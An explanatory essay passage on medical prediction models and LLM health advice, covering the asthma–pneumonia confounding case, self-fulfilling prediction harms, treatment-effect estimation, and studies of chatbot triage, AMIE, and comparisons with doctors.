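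Before the cars carry passengers on freeways again, Waymo could also test them at real closures with trained staff at the wheel, as in its current freeway tests outside California. The useful measure is the share of closures they enter, since a rate per mile would hide the problem again. If they meet *n* separate closures and enter none, the true rate is probably below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Entering none of 300 closures would therefore still be compatible with a true rate of one in 100, and ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 closures with none entered. Seven cars passing the same cones on the same night should count as little more than one test, because they would probably all make the same mistake.

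## Asthma, pneumonia and missing details: prediction and advice in medicine

A medical prediction model can be very accurate on average and still endanger one group of people. In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. One of the models learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma than for the rest.

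In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain that the pattern was real. Doctors thought these patients were in such danger that they usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) adds in a set of slides that people with asthma often seek medical help sooner.

The researchers found the asthma rule only because one of their models produced rules that people could read. Their neural networks were more accurate, but nobody could inspect what the networks had learned. The researchers could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns they didn't know of, for instance in pregnant women. So they chose a simpler model that let them see and change the weight given to each factor.

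Twenty years later, Caruana's team trained a newer readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom had died. It learned the asthma pattern again. It also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, and the team suspects that earlier and more aggressive care explains those patterns too.

### The question the hospital needed answered

Imagine a hospital with 200 pneumonia patients, half of whom have asthma. All the numbers are invented.

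| Patients | Current treatment | Deaths under current treatment | Deaths if all were treated at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with asthma | Intensive care | 5 | 25 |
| 100 without asthma | Ordinary ward | 11 | 13 |

A model trained on this hospital's records would predict a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma and 11% for the others. Both predictions are correct as long as doctors keep treating patients as they do now. But suppose the hospital has to treat half of the patients at home and chooses those with the lower predicted risk. It will send home everyone with asthma, and 36 patients will die instead of 16. If it sent home the patients without asthma instead, 18 would die.

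The model estimates how likely a patient is to die given the care that such patients usually get. The hospital needed to know how likely the patient would be to die at home, and how much admission would reduce that risk. In Pearl's notation, the model gives P(death | asthma), while the decision depends on

P(death | do(home), asthma) − P(death | do(admit), asthma)

This is an intervention question. A hospital that admits everyone with asthma can't answer it from its records, because they contain no information for filling in the last column of the table.

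### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Van Amsterdam, Van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a hospital can miss such a mistake even if it checks the model's accuracy once it is in use.

One example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a hospital reserves it for the patients who are likely to live longest. It uses a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour is growing, since patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would benefit most.

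Suppose that when everyone gets radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. Without radiotherapy, survival stays at 60% for slow-growing tumours but falls to 20% for fast-growing ones. Under the new policy, 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours therefore die within six months.

The model nevertheless seems to improve. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. If the two groups are the same size, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the policy has widened the survival gap that the model predicts.

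The proof covers a simple setting in which a hospital used to treat everyone or no one and now uses a model to divide patients into two groups. If the treatment helps both groups and the hospital gives it to those with the better outlook, the AUC will not fall. The change harms patients if the hospital used to treat everyone and helps them if it used to treat no one.

A useful model can also seem to get worse. If doctors start giving an effective drug to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, the drug will prevent some of the predicted heart attacks and the AUC will fall. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might then stop using it.

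Hospitals can also check a model's calibration, for example whether 40% of the patients with a predicted survival rate of 40% do survive. In the radiotherapy example this would reveal a problem, since only 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumours now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that stays perfectly calibrated is useless for decisions, because it has changed nobody's treatment or has changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A good model should therefore lose its calibration because patients do better than it predicts. Even then, the improvement may have another cause, such as a change in how ill the patients are.

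The pneumonia case falls outside the proof because doctors were already treating patients with asthma differently. But the mistake is the same, since both models predict outcomes under past care and the hospital uses them to change that care. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving a model to randomly chosen clinicians and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. They point out that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring focuses on predictive performance, which would not reveal this kind of harm.

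### Predicting the effect of treatment

Another approach is to build models that predict the outcome under each treatment. For patients with characteristics *x*, such a model estimates

benefit(x) = P(survival | do(treat), x) − P(survival | do(not treat), x)

Statisticians call this the conditional average treatment effect. One simple method is to fit one model to patients who received the treatment and another to patients who didn't, then subtract one prediction from the other. In the invented hospital, admission benefits patients with asthma by 20 percentage points and the others by 2, so the hospital would send the others home.

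The best data come from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. Estimates from ordinary medical records require stronger assumptions:

- **The records include every confounder.** If doctors admit patients who look very ill but don't record how they look, admission will seem more dangerous than it is.
- **Patients of every kind have received each treatment.** Otherwise the model has to guess how some of them would respond.
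- **The treatment means the same thing in the records and in future use.** Home care with a daily visit from a nurse, for example, is different from home care without one.

The pneumonia records probably can't show how safe home care is for patients who also have asthma. If nearly all of these patients went to hospital, the records contain little about how they fare at home. The few who stayed at home were probably the mildest cases, which would make home care look safer than it is. Sending patients with asthma home at random would answer the question, but it would be unethical.

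Caruana and colleagues therefore suggest using medical knowledge to correct the model by hand, either by removing asthma from it or by making asthma raise the risk. This prevents the worst mistake but doesn't supply the missing number. Removing asthma treats these patients as average, and making it raise the risk requires someone to decide by how much.

### What patients leave out

Language models can learn a lot from medical texts, including that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but they may have very little information about the person asking. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year.

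Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well LLMs help people make medical decisions in a study of 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a doctor-written description of a medical problem and imagined having it at home. They then named the conditions it might be and chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some were randomly assigned GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ to help them. The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

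When the models received the full description, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than the other participants at choosing an action and significantly worse at naming a condition.

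The transcripts show roughly where the models' knowledge got lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. Of the total loss of at least 60 percentage points, about 26 points arose because the model did not mention a relevant condition, and at least 34 arose because people left the condition out of their answers after the model had mentioned it.

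Missing details probably explain much of the 26-point loss, but the models also misread some messages, and Bean and colleagues do not separate the two causes. In 16 of the 30 conversations they read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, but the other nine apparently never did. One user whose description pointed to gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

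Two users of GPT-4o described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one said the headache had come on suddenly, which is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. The model told that user to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistent advice on very similar messages, but whether the headache was sudden matters medically. The model's more serious mistake was not asking the second user how the headache began. A model could infer the missing fact in the car wash question from general knowledge, but only the patient can say whether a headache was sudden.

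The larger loss came when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better. A model that asks better questions would still have to make clear which of its suggestions matters most.

Doctors learn to ask for missing details. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched the final one. These patients were really ill, unlike Bean's participants, who were working from a script.

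The chatbots in Bean's study date from 2024. Newer ones may ask more questions, but how patients describe themselves can still sway them. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reports that OpenAI's health chatbot was more likely to suggest less urgent care when users, or friends or relatives they mentioned, played down the symptoms.

### A chatbot that takes a history

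Google's AMIE is designed to elicit details that patients leave out. It keeps a list of possible diagnoses and missing information, uses the list to choose its questions, and summarises the information it has gathered so that the patient can correct it. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version built on Gemini 2.5 with 100 patients of a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. The patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an appointment, while a doctor monitored the conversation for safety.

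For the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 90% of cases. Its first choice was right in 56%. Brodeur and colleagues give no matching percentages for the clinic's own doctors and nurse practitioners. Other doctors rated both sets of diagnoses and plans without being told whose they were. Their ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

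The clinicians had an advantage because they received AMIE's conversation and list of diagnoses before the appointment, though some had no time to read them. This access may also have raised AMIE's score, because in 52 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it depended on the judgment of clinicians who may have seen AMIE's suggestions. AMIE did slightly less well in the 46 cases that a test confirmed, though its accuracy remained high.

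No conversation was stopped for safety reasons, but the supervising doctor once had to correct AMIE's statement that a patient's past surgery was still in the future. The clinic excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health problems, so the trial doesn't show how AMIE would handle the cases where a missed detail is most dangerous.

Developers can test how a chatbot handles missing details by using a set of similar patients. The first says that a headache came on suddenly. The second has the same headache but mentions its sudden onset only if asked. The third has a headache that built up slowly. A good chatbot should send the first two to hospital but not the third.

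### Exam questions without the expected answer

Language models' high scores on medical exams, which are one reason to expect good advice from them, may depend partly on familiar answers. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer to each of 100 multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions in March and April 2025.

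| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The paper's text and table differ on which drop belongs to each of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* uses the same order as the table.

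Bedi and colleagues argue that a model which reasoned through the medicine would do equally well on both versions, but this is a little too strict. To choose "None of the other answers", a model has to be confident that every other option is wrong, while the original question only requires it to find the best one. Doctors might also do worse on the altered questions, but none took the test. Still, it is hard to attribute a drop of more than 30 points entirely to the format. Doctors sometimes have to recognise that none of the obvious diagnoses fits, and several of these models did badly at the exam equivalent.

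The two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least. Models of late 2026 also reason at length and are much more capable, so these results are a poor guide to how they would do.

### Comparisons with doctors

Some of the best evidence in favour of AI comes from a study of real emergency patients that *Science* published in April 2026. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, and experienced doctors diagnosed 76 patients at a Boston hospital from the same written records. Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* reports that with only the information available on arrival, o1 was right 67% of the time and the doctors 50–55%. With more detail, o1 scored 82% and the doctors 70–79%, a gap of only about two patients between o1 and the better doctor. On treatment plans, the AI scored 89% and doctors 34%.

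KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who was getting worse. The medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. The AI identified a history of lupus in the records and correctly suggested that the lupus was inflaming the patient's heart, using context that others had overlooked. But somebody had already questioned the patient and written down the answers, which members of the public in Bean's study had to do for themselves. Both o1 and the doctors it was compared with also had only text, whereas doctors treating a patient can look and listen.

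Microsoft reported an even larger advantage in October 2026 for a system that imitates a panel of specialists and works through a case step by step. The system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in a simulation, according to *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (Fox News, 2026). *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, which would put the physicians' score below about 42%. Complex cases are a hard test for generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist.

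In 2025, a less favourable study tested 21 models on 29 standard cases, revealing each case in stages so that the models had to reason before they had all the facts. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that the models had particular trouble listing the conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. According to Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities*, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 78%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest, 64%. The evaluators marked the answers against a medical reference manual, so a score of 78% does not show that a model did worse than a doctor would have.

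### From better notes to healthier patients

A trial in Kenya measured patient outcomes, using the kind of design that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly divided 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, into two groups. An AI tool checked one group's notes during consultations. Michigan Public (2026) identifies the model as GPT-4o and quotes an officer named Njeri as saying that a boy "would have just gone home" if the tool had not helped her notice his illness.

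The officers with AI kept better notes, and expert reviewers were more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of the other officers' patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool was safe and that any benefit is probably modest. The trial compared only averages, so Njeri may still be right about the boy.

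The effect may have been small partly because officers often didn't act fully on good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised its most serious type of alert. They rated its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. The officers followed the advice fully in about 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The experts considered the officers' decision on whether to follow it justified in 28% of cases.

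Treatment also rarely failed in either group, which made a modest benefit hard to detect. A hospital that wants to try a newer model could run a larger trial, or one limited to patients at higher risk. It should record which advice clinicians reject and why, because a more accurate model will not help much if they keep rejecting good advice.
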